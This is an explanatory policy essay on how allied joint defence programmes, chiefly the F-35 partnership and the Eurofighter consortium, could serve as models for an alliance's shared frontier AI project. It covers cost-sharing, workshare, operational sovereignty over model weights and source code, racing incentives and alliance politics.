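# Allied joint defence technology programmes as models for an alliance's AI project

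## What is an allied AI project, and what military motive would it have to meet?

Allied states have long developed weapons together, sharing the cost, the factory work and, to widely varying degrees, the decisions. Some writers on AI policy propose that they do the same with artificial intelligence. In an allied AI project, several allied governments would pay for and oversee the development of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at the time), keep their rivals out, and openly use the result to defend the alliance's members. No alliance has such a project, so the best evidence on how one would work comes from existing joint defence programmes.

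Four of those programmes cover most of the forms an AI project could take. The F-35 stealth fighter is a lead-nation partnership, in which the United States pays the most and makes the decisions, while partner countries buy in at different tiers. Britain, Germany, Italy and Spain build the Eurofighter Typhoon as a consortium, in which partners of similar weight make decisions by agreement. AUKUS Pillar II is a technology-sharing agreement between Australia, Britain and the United States that covers AI among other advanced technologies. DIANA, the Defence Innovation Accelerator for the North Atlantic, is NATO's start-up accelerator, which helps young companies adapt their products for military use.

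The record of allied joint defence programmes helps answer two questions about a shared AI project. The first is whether the project would satisfy its members' wish for military advantage, so that they stop seeking that advantage alone. The second is whether it would make the race with a rival bloc faster or more dangerous. Both answers also depend on what states want from military AI.

### How it differs from the alternatives

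Private companies build today's frontier AI, and the leading ones are in the United States. Governments deal with them as customers, regulators and occasionally shareholders. A government can give a company substantial help without turning it into a state project. The British firm Cosine, for example, plans to train its Lumen Sovereign model entirely on the Isambard-AI supercomputer, using computing time from the government's £500 million Sovereign AI programme, according to Tech.eu's *Cosine secures industry backing for Britain's first sovereign frontier model* (2026). Cosine and its partners will still decide what the model is for.

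In a national project, one government pays and decides. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a similar programme, modelled on the Manhattan Project, to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI here means AI at least as able as the most competent humans in every kind of mental work. At the other extreme, a global civilian project would admit rivals and rule out military use.

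The philosopher William MacAskill describes something close to an allied AI project in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). His "international AGI project" is one that several governments sponsor and meaningfully oversee, and he mainly has in mind a coalition of democracies that includes the United States. He expects it to limit any one country's power more than an American national project would, but with more bureaucracy and more places from which secrets could leak. He thinks it is more feasible than a United Nations project, but less legitimate and less likely to include China, whose exclusion could lead to racing or conflict. An allied AI project adds military use, which is not part of his definition.

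### What governments have agreed so far

By November 2026 no group of allied governments had publicly agreed to build a frontier model together, though allies had agreed to cooperate on AI in several other ways. That month the United States and nine partners, including Britain, Japan, India and the United Arab Emirates, signed a declaration on securing AI supply chains (Anews, *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains*, 2026). Canada is to join Europe's shared supercomputer programme (McLauchlan, *Canada to join European supercomputer program, collaborate on tech priorities*, 2026). Under the *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (Cabinet Office, 2026), Britain and Canada share information on the risks of frontier models and may evaluate some of them together.

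When allies develop military AI jointly, the projects are small and specific. The UK government's *New partnership set to see the UK and Ukraine develop battle-winning technology* describes two such projects, one that turns buried fibre-optic cables into a giant sensor and another that explores low-power chips for drones. In the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence*, British and Norwegian ministers promised only to explore closer work between their defence AI units, which might lead to joint development and testing.

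Cohere, a Canadian company that is merging with Germany's Aleph Alpha, comes closest to being an AI developer backed by two allied governments. Canada will invest up to C$1.6 billion, on a commercial basis and alongside private investors such as Nvidia, according to Global News' *Ottawa to invest up to $1.6B in Canadian AI firm Cohere*. Germany plans to take a stake for a symbolic €1 that carries extensive special rights, and defence is among the fields Cohere is to serve, according to NewsBreak's *Germany investing symbolic €1 stake in Canadian AI firm Cohere*. But each government has bargained for itself. Canada obtained a headquarters, technical jobs and computing infrastructure, and Germany obtained commitments on jobs, research and investment. These terms fall well short of joint oversight of what the company trains and who may use it. So far, Evan Solomon, Canada's AI minister, has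 only called for closer cooperation, in which coalitions of like-minded countries would build AI as well as govern it, according to Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026).

### The military motive in three parts

The military motive is a state's desire for advanced AI because it expects a military advantage from it or fears that a rival will gain one. It has three parts: having the capability, being able to control its use without another state's consent, and not falling behind a rival. In practice, a project could fully satisfy one of these and fail on another.

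Having the capability means that a state's own armed forces can use a good enough model for the tasks they care about, such as finding weaknesses in software, sifting intelligence or guiding drones. Most allies cannot achieve this alone. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025), a proposal from researchers at Oxford and other institutes, argues that a partnership of "AI bridge powers" could build frontier models. It starts from the concentration of AI computing capacity, estimating that the United States controls about 75% of the world's total, China 15% and the European Union 5%. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) starts from the same premise, that no middle power can match American or Chinese AI on its own.

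The United States already has the capability through its own companies, so this first part of the motive applies mainly to the smaller members. Washington would need other reasons to join a shared project, and MacAskill suggests cost-sharing, foreign talent and a secure supply of chips.

Control is harder to share. Defence planners use the term operational sovereignty for a state's ability to use, repair and modify a weapon or system without another state's consent. For AI, this depends largely on having the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because whoever holds a copy can run the model on suitable computers. A state without the weights has hosted access, meaning that it uses a model running on someone else's machines, and the host can limit the service or cut it off.

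Britain faced a limited version of this in 2026. Its AI Security Institute tests new models before release under voluntary agreements with the developers. In September, the White House reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the institute pending an American review. The following month the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that the institute was evaluating the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He added that a country reliant on someone else's technology has "to be clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. No army lost a tool it was using, but if the reports are right, the American government asked companies to keep their newest models from a close ally, and Britain relied on talks to resolve the matter.

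Wanting not to fall behind differs from wanting control, because it depends on what somebody else has. A state can own a capable model, answer to nobody for its use, and still feel unsafe because a rival's model is better. For example, Cosine intends customers to run Lumen Sovereign entirely inside their own infrastructure. That would give a British user a lot of control, but it would not by itself show whether Britain was keeping up with China.

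The fear of a rival getting a powerful weapon first predates AI. In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, the political scientist Jervis (1978) recalls the American argument over whether to rush the hydrogen bomb. Opponents of a crash programme thought the United States was secure enough to let the Soviet Union take a lead without suffering harm. Advocates replied, "If we let the Russians get the super first, catastrophe becomes all but certain." The two camps disagreed about how much harm the United States would suffer by coming second, and Jervis treats that harm as the strongest driver of this kind of competition.

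In the AI debate, the claim that coming second would be ruinous rests on the idea of a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that whoever has it can take control over everyone else. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, set out the reasoning before attacking it. It takes four assumptions: that someone can build AGI soon, that sole control of it yields a decisive advantage, that a nation's safety depends on who gets that advantage, and that a rival is racing or is likely to. They then put the case for racing as a game between two states:

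| | The other state holds back | The other state races |
|---|---|---|
| **A state holds back** | 3 | 0 |
| **A state races** | 4 | 2 |

The numbers are the first state's payoffs, and only their order matters. Racing is better if the other side holds back (4 against 3) and better if it races (2 against 0), so both race and get 2 each, although both would have preferred the 3 they would get if both held back. The first comparison reflects the hope of getting ahead of a rival that holds back, and the second reflects the fear of holding back alone. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that the gain from winning or the danger of losing is so great, because the first state to reach AGI may not be able to dominate the others, and without a decisive advantage for the winner, the loser can catch up. They add that racing makes the opponent more likely to race too.

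James Fearon gives another reason for doubt in a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*. He expects that AGI will neither make a first strike reliable enough to disarm a well-prepared nuclear power nor provide a perfect defence against its weapons. If he is right, a nuclear-armed state that comes second in AI would still be very hard to conquer. But most members of an alliance have no nuclear weapons of their own, so they would have this protection only through an ally's promise. In the same collection, Karl Mueller observes that stability depends on what leaders believe about the technology, whether or not they are right. By that measure the military motive remains, since the American government's AI Action Plan of 2025 calls it "imperative that the United States and its allies win this race".

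### Why a civilian project would leave the motive in place

If the allies pooled their money and talent but barred military use, a general staff that wanted AI for cyber defence or targeting would still have to buy it from companies or build its own. Each member would also have less control over military use, where control matters most to the state, because its partners would enforce the ban even on a model it had helped to pay for. A ban that bound only the members would not limit the rival's military programme. If the rival joined and accepted the ban, the members would still have to trust that it was not running a separate military programme.

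Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, argue that limits on AI would be hard to verify. They say its civilian and military uses are so entangled, and often so nearly the same in function, that checking compliance would mean looking deep into a state's military and economic secrets.

The strongest objection to this argument is that a civilian model can also do military work. A member with a copy of the weights would then have a military capability in reserve, whatever the charter says, and this may partly meet the military motive. The objection has some force, but a capability that a state may use only by breaking its word to its allies is a poor basis for defence planning, because officers cannot train on it openly, feed it classified data or build it into other systems. Nor will a rival that expects members to break the rule in a crisis be much reassured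 by the rule. The civilian label may therefore do less to restrain rivals than it seems to, while giving the members' own defence ministries nothing they can count on. These two weaknesses are the starting point of the case for a project that openly serves defence, which could meet the military motive directly but would have to deal with the consequences.

### What the project would do to rivals and to allies

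For rivals, this creates a security dilemma, in which steps one side takes for its own safety make the other side less safe, so the other side responds in kind. Jervis's example is the naval rivalry before the First World War. Britain needed a navy large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but that navy could also raid coasts, stop trade and cut off colonies. When Germany built a powerful fleet, the British saw it as a weapon aimed at them. Sir Edward Grey, the foreign secretary, told the king that a superior German fleet would let the German army conquer Britain, whereas no British naval victory could bring Britain nearer to Berlin. Jervis judges that Grey was half right. Germany did intend its fleet as a tool against Britain, but the British overlooked how exposed German colonies and trade were to the British navy.

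AI is easy to misread in the same way. A model that finds flaws in an ally's software so that engineers can repair them can also find flaws in a rival's software, and the rival cannot tell from outside how the model is being used.

The security dilemma applies to states that would be content with things as they are but cannot be sure of one another. Snyder (1984) notes in *The Security Dilemma in Alliance Politics* that an alliance against a state that plainly means to expand does not defeat its own purpose. People who disagree about an allied AI project often disagree about which kind of state China is.

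Snyder himself writes about relations within the alliance. An ally fears abandonment, which is being left alone in a crisis, and entrapment, which is being drawn into a partner's conflict over interests it does not share or shares only in part. He credits both concepts to the political scientist Michael Mandelbaum. Reducing one fear increases the other, because an ally that binds itself closely to its partner to avoid being left alone has less freedom to stay out of that partner's quarrels.

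Snyder writes that fear of abandonment constrained Grey in the decade before 1914. Grey understood that the tightening bond between Britain, France and Russia was provoking Germany, but he feared that France and Russia would desert him if he tried to conciliate Berlin. *How to entrap your protector* gives an example of entrapment, the crisis before the Crimean War, in which the Ottoman Empire pulled Britain in. The article disputes the increasingly common scholarly view that entrapment is a rare and exaggerated danger.

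Members of an AI project would have both fears. A small member with hosted access would worry that the host might switch the model off when it was needed, or make good service depend on support for some unrelated policy. If it had also helped to build the model and kept some of the data centres on its soil, it would worry that a partner might use the model in a war it had opposed, making those data centres targets. The obvious protection is a say over how partners use the model, but partners would then have the same say over the member's own use, which conflicts with its wish for control. MacAskill's draft has a rule of this sort, under which nobody could decrypt the weights unless two thirds of the founding members agreed. It would stop the United States from taking the model for itself, but it would also stop Canada or Japan from using the weights in an emergency without that agreement.

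## How does the F-35 partnership divide cost, work and control?

The F-35 programme is the largest example of a lead-nation partnership, and the researcher Haydn Belfield has proposed it as a template for allied work on AI. The American company Lockheed Martin builds the aircraft. Partner countries helped pay for its development and their companies make parts of it, but the United States does not share the most sensitive technology.

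The F-35A uses ordinary runways, the F-35B can land vertically, and the F-35C flies from aircraft carriers, according to the Congressional Research Service's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter (JSF) Program* (2022). By December 2024 nineteen governments had agreed to buy F-35s, and seven of them were partners that shared the cost of development, according to the same service's *F-35 Lightning II* (2024). The others buy a finished product.

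### The American office at the centre

The US Department of Defense manages the programme through a Joint Program Office. The main contracts go to Lockheed Martin for the aircraft and Pratt & Whitney for the engine, and these companies hire suppliers in the United States and abroad. Partner governments make their agreements with the Department of Defense.

According to *Joint Strike Fighter Acquisition* (2003), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, each of the eight original partners signed a common framework memorandum and its own supplement. The governments negotiated new agreements for early demonstration, full development and production, and taking part in one phase gave a partner no right to join the next. If a partner refused to pay a legitimate cost, the United States could recover the money in the next round of talks or, in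 the worst case, exclude that partner from the next phase.

Partners had several ways to make themselves heard. An executive committee with one representative from each country reviewed progress and checked that members met the financial terms. Partners also posted staff to the programme office, where a "national deputy" kept the home ministry informed and sometimes lobbied for the country's companies. Partners could take complaints to the US Department of Defense, which American officials described as a "court of appeals", although the United States, the strongest member, also ran the programme.

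### What each partner paid and what it received

A partner's financial contribution determined which of three levels it joined. In 2003 the Department of Defense expected the development phase to cost $33.1 billion. Britain, the only Level I partner, promised $2.056 billion, and dividing the second figure by the first gives a share of 6.2%. Britain planned to buy 150 of the 3,165 aircraft that the members then expected to order, or 4.7%. The same calculation for each country, using GAO's figures, gives this picture:

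| Country | Level | Development contribution ($ million) | Share of development cost | Planned aircraft | Share of aircraft | Staff in programme office |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Lead | 28,565 | 86.3% | 2,443 | 77.2% | Runs the office |
| Britain | I | 2,056 | 6.2% | 150 | 4.7% | 10 |
| Italy | II | 1,028 | 3.1% | 131 | 4.1% | 5 |
| Netherlands | II | 800 | 2.4% | 85 | 2.7% | 3 |
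| Turkey | III | 175 | 0.5% | 100 | 3.2% | 1 |
| Australia | III | 144 | 0.4% | 100 | 3.2% | 1 |
| Norway | III | 122 | 0.4% | 48 | 1.5% | 1 |
| Denmark | III | 110 | 0.3% | 48 | 1.5% | 1 |
| Canada | III | 100 | 0.3% | 60 | 1.9% | 1 |

The table counts only money. Some partners also contributed in kind, as Denmark did by lending an F-16 for flight tests.

Together the partners paid 13.7% of the development cost and planned to buy 22.8% of the aircraft. Their development contributions per planned aircraft varied widely between levels. Britain paid about $13.7 million, more than the American figure of $11.7 million, while the Level III partners paid between about $1.4 million and $2.5 million. In exchange for paying less, the Level III partners had little say over the programme.

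Britain's funding gave it real influence over the programme. One of its ten staff was deputy head of the team responsible for engineering the whole aircraft. British officials helped decide when to give up performance to save money, and Britain took part in the final choice of contractor. The aircraft's requirements also included British military needs. Each Level III partner had only one staff member, who also served as national deputy, and had no direct vote on requirements.

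Higher-level partners also had broader rights to use technical data. Britain could use the programme's data for any version of the aircraft, including in later national projects. Italy could do so for the runway and vertical-landing versions, and the Netherlands for the runway version and its existing F-16s. Level III partners could use the data only for the joint project.

Partners at every level would receive aircraft before other customers and could collect a share of the levies on sales to non-partner countries. The United States also excused Britain, Italy and the Netherlands from the surcharge it normally adds to recover its research costs, but promised the Level III partners only that it would consider excusing them.

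The terms of each partnership tier were negotiable. The United States asked Britain for about 10% of the development cost, or $2.5 billion, which was more than Britain could fund. The United States accepted less, and in exchange Britain gave up some of its rights to dispose of project equipment and to sell or transfer the technology to other countries. The United States then reduced the contributions it sought from the other partners in proportion.

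### Development, acquisition and lifetime cost

The partners' 13.7% share applied only to development, which is the cost of designing and testing the aircraft. Acquisition cost adds the price of buying the aircraft and building facilities for them. Lifetime cost also includes decades of flying, repairs and spare parts. Each country buys its own aircraft, so Britain's 6.2% share of development cannot be used to estimate its share of these larger costs.

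The costs of developing, buying and operating the F-35 have all grown for the United States. According to GAO's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter* (2025), the development estimate rose from $34.4 billion in 2001 to $55.2 billion in 2012 and $87.4 billion in December 2023. Total acquisition cost rose from $233 billion to $485 billion over the same period. Operating and maintaining the planned American fleet of 2,470 aircraft over the programme's 77-year life will cost at least another $1.58 trillion, which takes the lifetime total above $2 trillion. The acquisition figures are not adjusted for inflation, which accounts for some of their growth.

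The partners were protected from part of the cost growth because their development contributions were fixed, and Washington could not raise them without their consent. The expected cost of development rose from $21.2 billion to $33.1 billion between 1996 and 2003, and the partners paid none of the increase because it came from American decisions unrelated to them. If their $4.5 billion had stayed the same while development costs grew to the 2012 figure, their share would have fallen from 13.7% to about 8%.

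The fixed contribution did not protect partners from American decisions that affected price and timing. When a programme runs over budget, the Department of Defense tends to delay production, order fewer aircraft or remove features. Ordering fewer aircraft raises the price of each one for every buyer. Britain was building an aircraft carrier for delivery in 2012 and needed the jets to arrive in time, but it could not control the schedule.

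Partners have more power over how the members divide shared costs, and in this one area the lead-nation partnership works more like a consortium. By March 2024 the programme had nearly 100 rules for splitting the costs of production, maintenance and later upgrades, and departing from a rule requires the consent of every affected participant. GAO's *F-35 Sustainment* (2026) reports that American officials complain these arrangements limit their flexibility.

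### How companies won the work

In many joint weapons programmes, a country that pays 10% of the cost can expect its industry to receive about 10% of the work. The United States rejected this workshare rule for the F-35. GAO had found that collaborative programmes that put workshare first, such as the Medium Extended Air Defense System, had run into cost and schedule problems. Sharing production of the earlier F-16 among European companies had also made it more expensive to manufacture.

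For the F-35, the agreements instead required contractors to choose suppliers by competition as far as was practical, a principle the Department of Defense called "best value". Lockheed Martin ran the competitions and said that it ignored bidders' nationality. The Dutch company Fokker won a contract to develop doors for the airframe. When partner governments complained that their companies had lost, the Americans explained that the bids had been far too expensive and advised them on how to do better.

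Politics still affected the results. Some partners told GAO that they would struggle to keep support at home unless their companies won contracts worth about as much as the country had paid in. Most partners had a clause allowing them to leave the development phase if they were unhappy with their industry's share. Lockheed Martin therefore signed agreements with some governments and suppliers that set out which contracts they could bid for and what the work might be worth. In at least one case, it promised a foreign company a fixed package of work that would cover much of that country's expected return. Department of Defense officials said they did not know exactly what the agreements contained, but they acknowledged that the agreements departed from open competition and hoped they would not become common.

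Washington gave Lockheed Martin a financial incentive to be attentive to the partners. The development contract guaranteed no fee, but the company could earn almost $2.5 billion if the programme office judged that it had performed well. For six months from November 2002, that assessment included how the company treated partner suppliers.

American export controls were another obstacle, because companies in partner countries often could not see the technical details they needed for a bid until the US government approved the transfer. The programme needed more than 400 such approvals and amendments in its first phase, and officials expected over 1,000 in the next. One partner said that delays had stopped some of its companies from bidding and made some American companies reluctant to work with foreign ones. In October 2002 the State Department approved a single licence covering routine, unclassified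 data for more than 200 partner suppliers, but companies' worries about liability delayed its use until March 2003. The licence excluded classified information and sensitive technology in areas such as stealth and radar, so partner companies still could not compete on equal terms for work that required them.

### Source code, data and spare parts

Paying for development did not guarantee partners operational sovereignty over their aircraft. In March 2006 Lord Drayson, the British minister for defence procurement, told a US Senate committee that Britain would not buy the F-35 unless it received the technology needed to operate the aircraft independently. The dispute centred on the software's source code, the human-readable instructions that programmers need to change a program. Without the code, Britain would depend on Americans to fix a fault or add a new weapon.

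That May, President George W. Bush and Prime Minister Tony Blair announced that Britain would be able to operate, upgrade and maintain the aircraft while retaining operational sovereignty. Britain, the partner that had paid the most, had threatened to leave, but it signed the production agreement in December. The political commitment it had obtained did not include the source code. In 2009 Jon Schreiber, who led the programme's international work, said that no partner would receive the code and that the United States would develop and distribute the upgrades itself.

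Israel was never a partner in the F-35 programme. It is nonetheless the only country known to have negotiated changes to the aircraft's software, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *F-35 : un ex-officier de la CIA prévient* (2026). In 2003 it was a "security cooperation participant", paying about $50 million for limited information and the chance to request its own version of the aircraft. It had no staff in the programme office, but its terms allowed studies of how to fit Israeli systems into the jet. Israel's case suggests that a country's bilateral relationship with Washington can matter more than its place in the partnership.

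Spare parts create another form of dependence. Members share a worldwide pool of parts, repair depots and training, so no country has to build a complete support system of its own. In 2012 the programme decided that the US government owns F-35 parts whenever they are not installed on an aircraft. A partner that owns its jets outright may therefore still need American-owned parts to keep them flying.

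The American government depends on its contractors in turn. GAO has warned since 2014 that the programme office lacks technical data it needs for maintenance, often because the data is expensive or negotiations with companies are slow. In 2025 GAO found that military maintainers could not repair serious corrosion without the contractor's help. A partner that wants to maintain its own aircraft may therefore need information that the American government does not have.

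Partners have some leverage because they can threaten to leave. Insinna (2019), in *Two F-35 partners threatened to quit the program*, reported from US Defense Department documents that two partners had made this threat because of serious problems with the programme. Both partners stayed in the programme.

### Turkey's removal

The United States can also force a partner out, as it did with Turkey. Turkey had joined at Level III, paid $175 million towards development and planned to buy 100 aircraft, as many as Australia. Turkish companies made parts for the whole fleet. Turkey bought the Russian S-400 air defence system over American objections and began to receive it in July 2019. The US government feared that operating the S-400 near the F-35 would help Russia learn how to detect the aircraft. Within days of the first delivery, it announced that it was removing Turkey from the programme.

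Congress then barred deliveries to Turkey unless the administration could certify, among other things, that Turkey no longer had the S-400. It also set aside savings from falling aircraft costs to pay for new sources of parts, according to an earlier edition of the Congressional Research Service's briefing. Removing a partner that supplied components therefore took money and effort from the remaining members, but this did not keep Turkey in the programme. By June 2026 the programme had seven international partners, down from eight.

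Washington's concern about the S-400 was serious, because a rival that learned how to detect the F-35 would endanger every country that flies it. An alliance needs a way to deal with a member that exposes shared secrets to a rival. But the case also showed the smaller partners that one government could decide when a member's conduct justified removal, and that past payments would not protect a member's place in the programme.

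### The "kill switch" and doubts about American reliability

In 2025, as confidence in the Trump administration fell in several allied countries, a claim spread that the United States could remotely disable foreign F-35s with a hidden "kill switch". The programme office said no such switch existed. Lockheed Martin has consistently said the same and maintains that customers keep operational control of their aircraft. TGRT Haber's *F-35 kullanacak müttefik ülkeler tedirgin*, a Turkish report that draws on Japan Times coverage, says experts have found no firm proof of a switch.

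The same experts think that the United States does not need one, because it could stop supplying spare parts or close the data links on which the aircraft relies. Björn Beam, a consultant and former CIA officer, makes a similar argument about a possible sale to Morocco, which Washington has not authorised. He compares the F-35 to a Mercedes whose maker still controls some of its functions, and thinks Washington could withhold software updates and leave the aircraft far less capable.

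An incident with a different system made this worry more concrete. In October 2026 Ukrainian forces reported that Starshield, a military satellite service built by SpaceX, had stopped working properly above about 160 km/h, which disrupted their fast drones. Marinero (2026), in *The F-35's Software Dependencies*, uses the episode to argue that an outside authority can limit a weapon without touching it. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, said that the US government owned and controlled the service and decided its limits, and later that Ukraine had broken the terms of use. Reports disagreed about who had ordered the restriction. The episode shows that an American supplier, or its government, can reduce what an ally's weapons can do during a war, though it doesn't prove anything about the F-35.

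A switch and a cut-off of support differ mainly in how quickly they would take effect. A switch would ground a fleet immediately, whereas aircraft without new parts and updates would decline over weeks or months, giving an ally time to fight, bargain or look for other supplies. Switzerland's air force ordered extra spare parts so that it could keep flying without the manufacturer's support, according to the head of its F-35 operations in Swissinfo's *Pentagon ‘blocked’ critical F-35 fighter jet report*. No public source establishes how long any fleet could keep flying without support.

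The doubts have affected some purchases but have not so far broken up the partnership. Canada, which helped fund development, is reviewing its order and has considered the Swedish Gripen. Experts doubt, however, that the Gripen would work well with Canada's other American systems and the air defence command it shares with the United States. Denmark, another partner, and Portugal, which is not a partner, have also begun to question buying the aircraft. Spain, which had considered the F-35, ruled it out in 2025 in favour of European aircraft.

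Germany has gone ahead with its €10 billion order for 35 F-35s. Its defence minister, Boris Pistorius, rejected the charge that this makes Germany dependent when he viewed the first of them in Texas in September 2026. He expects European forces to have 700 F-35s within a few years and argues that the United States will need European factories and expertise to maintain them all, according to wallstreetONLINE's *F-35-Kauf ist kein einseitiges Geschäft* (2026). Pistorius is right that both sides would lose from a break, but the United States could do without European maintenance for much longer than a European air force at war could do without parts.

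### Late deliveries, a smaller upgrade and low readiness

Lockheed Martin had delivered more than 1,100 F-35s by September 2025. Most of the countries that fly them could not have built a comparable stealth fighter alone. In military terms, they have obtained the capability they wanted. Its quality depends on how well the American office and its contractors perform, and GAO has found their performance poor.

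In 2024 Lockheed Martin delivered 110 aircraft, and every one was late. The average delay was 238 days, up from 61 in 2023. The main cause was Technology Refresh 3, a $1.9 billion package of new computer hardware and software. Meanwhile, the programme office had paid the contractors hundreds of millions of dollars in fees meant to encourage punctuality. A company could deliver an aircraft up to 60 days late and still earn part of the fee.

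Technology Refresh 3 also provides the computing power for Block 4, the programme's main upgrade. In 2018 the programme planned to deliver 66 new capabilities by 2026, including new weapons and better radar. The estimated cost then grew from $10.6 billion to $16.5 billion. After asking the partners which capabilities mattered most to them, the programme office reduced the upgrade to a smaller set, which it expects to complete in 2031 at the earliest, and postponed or dropped the rest. But a partner that needs a postponed capability cannot obtain the source code to build it.

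Readiness has declined even more steeply. GAO counts an American F-35 as "mission capable" when it can perform at least one of its assigned missions, and "fully mission capable" when it can perform all of them. Between fiscal years 2021 and 2025 the mission capable rate fell from 67% to 44% and the fully mission capable rate from 38% to 25%. Over the same period the American fleet grew from about 450 aircraft to more than 800. If the rates applied to every aircraft, the number able to perform all their missions would have risen only from about 170 to about 200. This is a rough calculation, because GAO's rates cover only aircraft held by operational and training units.

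Air Force officials blamed the latest fall partly on late software, which left newly delivered jets unable to perform missions, and also on corrosion and scarce parts. The programme office accepts that for years it bought aircraft faster than it built up the means to repair them. It now wants to raise the fully mission-capable rate to 65% by 2030, though officials expect readiness to get worse before it improves. Meeting that target would require $13.7 billion more than the American services had planned to spend through fiscal 2031.

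Between 2020 and 2023 the F-35 programme office paid Lockheed Martin more than $114 million in incentive fees linked to readiness and the supply of parts, but both generally stagnated or worsened, according to Defense News. In 19 of 39 assessment periods, the office and the company adjusted the readiness figure upwards to allow for problems outside the company's control. GAO estimates that without these adjustments the company would have earned about half as much. Lockheed Martin says it has invested more than $2 billion of its own money to speed up the supply of spare parts.

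These figures are for American aircraft, and a partner with a small fleet and a large stock of parts may do better. The Swiss air force says it has no concerns because its stocks are sized for its planned operations. But partners use the same suppliers, and the software delays affect their new aircraft too.

Outsiders also have less information than they did. In July 2026 the Pentagon stopped GAO from publishing its annual review of F-35 production and modernisation, for the first time in more than twenty years, according to the South China Morning Post's *Pentagon blocks review of F-35 project for first time* (2026). The programme office said that combining technical, readiness and commercial data in one document created a security risk. The aviation expert Bill Sweetman suspects that the office wanted to hide further delays. Members of the US defence committees received the report, but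 parliaments in the partner countries, which must approve the money for their own F-35s, have lost a yearly independent account of whether the aircraft is on schedule.

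## What happened when equal partners built the Eurofighter?

In the F-35 programme, one government decides and its partners adapt. Britain, Germany, Italy and Spain organised the Eurofighter Typhoon programme so that none of them could decide for the others. Each country has one vote, and major decisions need all four. A country that orders more aircraft gets more factory work but no extra votes. The resulting fighter compares well with its peers in air defence, but it reached the Royal Air Force (RAF) four and a half years late. France left the project before the design was complete.

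### One agency, two consortia and four votes

The governments buy the aircraft through a joint agency, the NATO Eurofighter and Tornado Management Agency (NETMA). The agency coordinates the project and manages the contracts, but the four governments make the decisions, according to *Management of the Typhoon Project* (2011), a review by the National Audit Office, Britain's public spending auditor. For example, all four must agree to an upgrade. A suggested timetable gives them 40 working days to decide, but they have often struggled to meet it.

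The companies copied this structure. BAE Systems, Airbus and Leonardo are the partners in Eurofighter Jagdflugzeug GmbH, which coordinates the industrial side, according to Eurofighter's *The Programme*. Rolls-Royce and engine makers from the other three countries formed a second consortium, Eurojet Turbo GmbH. According to a minister's answer in Hansard (1988), the joint agency would sign contracts with both consortia, and Britain would be liable for the work that went to British industry, plus 33% of the international administrative costs.

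Each country's share of the work matched its share of planned orders, a rule that Washington rejected for the F-35. When the four countries agreed on production, they expected to buy 620 aircraft: 232 for Britain, 180 for Germany, 121 for Italy and 87 for Spain. British industry therefore received 37.4% of the production work, Germany's 29.0%, Italy's 19.5% and Spain's 14.0%. Each country also has its own final assembly line.

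When a government changes its order, the partners have to renegotiate their shares of the work. All four cut their orders after the Cold War, but Britain cut proportionately less, so its share rose from 33% in development to 37.4% in production. Tying work to orders gives every government a reason to announce a large order early, because it secures jobs long before it has to pay for the aircraft. A share can also outlast the orders it was based on. According to the UK Defence Journal, the British defence minister Luke Pollard has told Parliament that Britain's 37% share applies to components for the aircraft that Germany and Italy are likely to order.

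### Why France left and built the Rafale

France belonged to the project at first. Britain, France, West Germany and Italy began talks in early 1983, and Spain joined that April. Michael Heseltine, the British defence secretary, argued that a national fighter would cost 15% to 20% more to develop than a joint one. The West German government insisted on including France, although a previous attempt at a joint fighter had collapsed only two years earlier, partly over French views on who should lead and which engine to use. *Eurofighter Typhoon* (Ritchie, 2025), a study for the RAF's Air Historical Branch, gives the fullest account of what followed.

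Much of the argument was about weight. Ministers used the aircraft's empty weight as a rough measure of its sophistication, and therefore its cost. British military advisers wanted about 10.5 tonnes and France initially wanted 8.5. In July 1984 the five ministers settled on 9.5 tonnes, which France treated as a fixed limit, while the other four countries expected the aircraft to gain another quarter of a tonne during development. Industry then reported that no aircraft of that weight could meet the five air forces' performance targets.

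The countries also wanted the aircraft for different jobs. Four of them mainly wanted an air-to-air fighter that could defeat the next generation of Soviet aircraft. France put more emphasis on ground attack and wanted the option of flying from its carrier *Foch*, whose catapult, arrestor gear and lifts limited how heavy its aircraft could be.

A lighter aircraft could also use a smaller engine. France wanted a thrust of 80 to 82 kilonewtons, which suited the new engine that the French company SNECMA had in mind. The other four wanted about 90, and Rolls-Royce argued for 93 so that the engine could compete with an American rival for exports. On both sides, the technical case matched the interests of the national engine maker.

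Leadership was even harder to settle. Dassault, the French aircraft manufacturer, expected to lead the project. It said French rules prevented it from sharing technical information until the governments had committed to the project. By February 1985 officials had two competing designs, one from Dassault and one from the other four companies. In June, France asked for a design office in Paris and a French technical director. The others wanted an equal partnership, in which Britain, France and West Germany would each have about a quarter of the work.

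The West German defence minister, Manfred Wörner, tried repeatedly to find a compromise. Officials met in Turin on 1 August 1985 and negotiated into the early hours. Britain, West Germany and Italy then signed an agreement for an aircraft weighing 9.75 tonnes, with 90 kilonewtons of thrust and a wing area of 50 square metres. Spain signed in September, but France never did.

Many British officials suspected that Dassault had been stalling to sell more of its Mirage 2000 fighters. Ritchie works mainly from British records, so this suspicion is easier to document than the French side. The French prime minister told Margaret Thatcher that French "technicians" opposed the joint aircraft but that President François Mitterrand strongly supported it. That October, Mitterrand proposed that the two rival projects cooperate. The other governments asked for specific proposals but never received any.

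France could leave because it had an alternative. Dassault was already working on a demonstrator, the ACX, which led to the Rafale, and it had foreign customers for the Mirage. Of the five countries, only France could realistically consider a national fighter. It approached Spain about joining the Rafale in 1987 and 1988, without success. Heseltine regretted that European companies would now spend 20 years competing in the same markets with similar aircraft. France had wanted to lead, and the offer of an equal partnership was not enough to keep it in the consortium.

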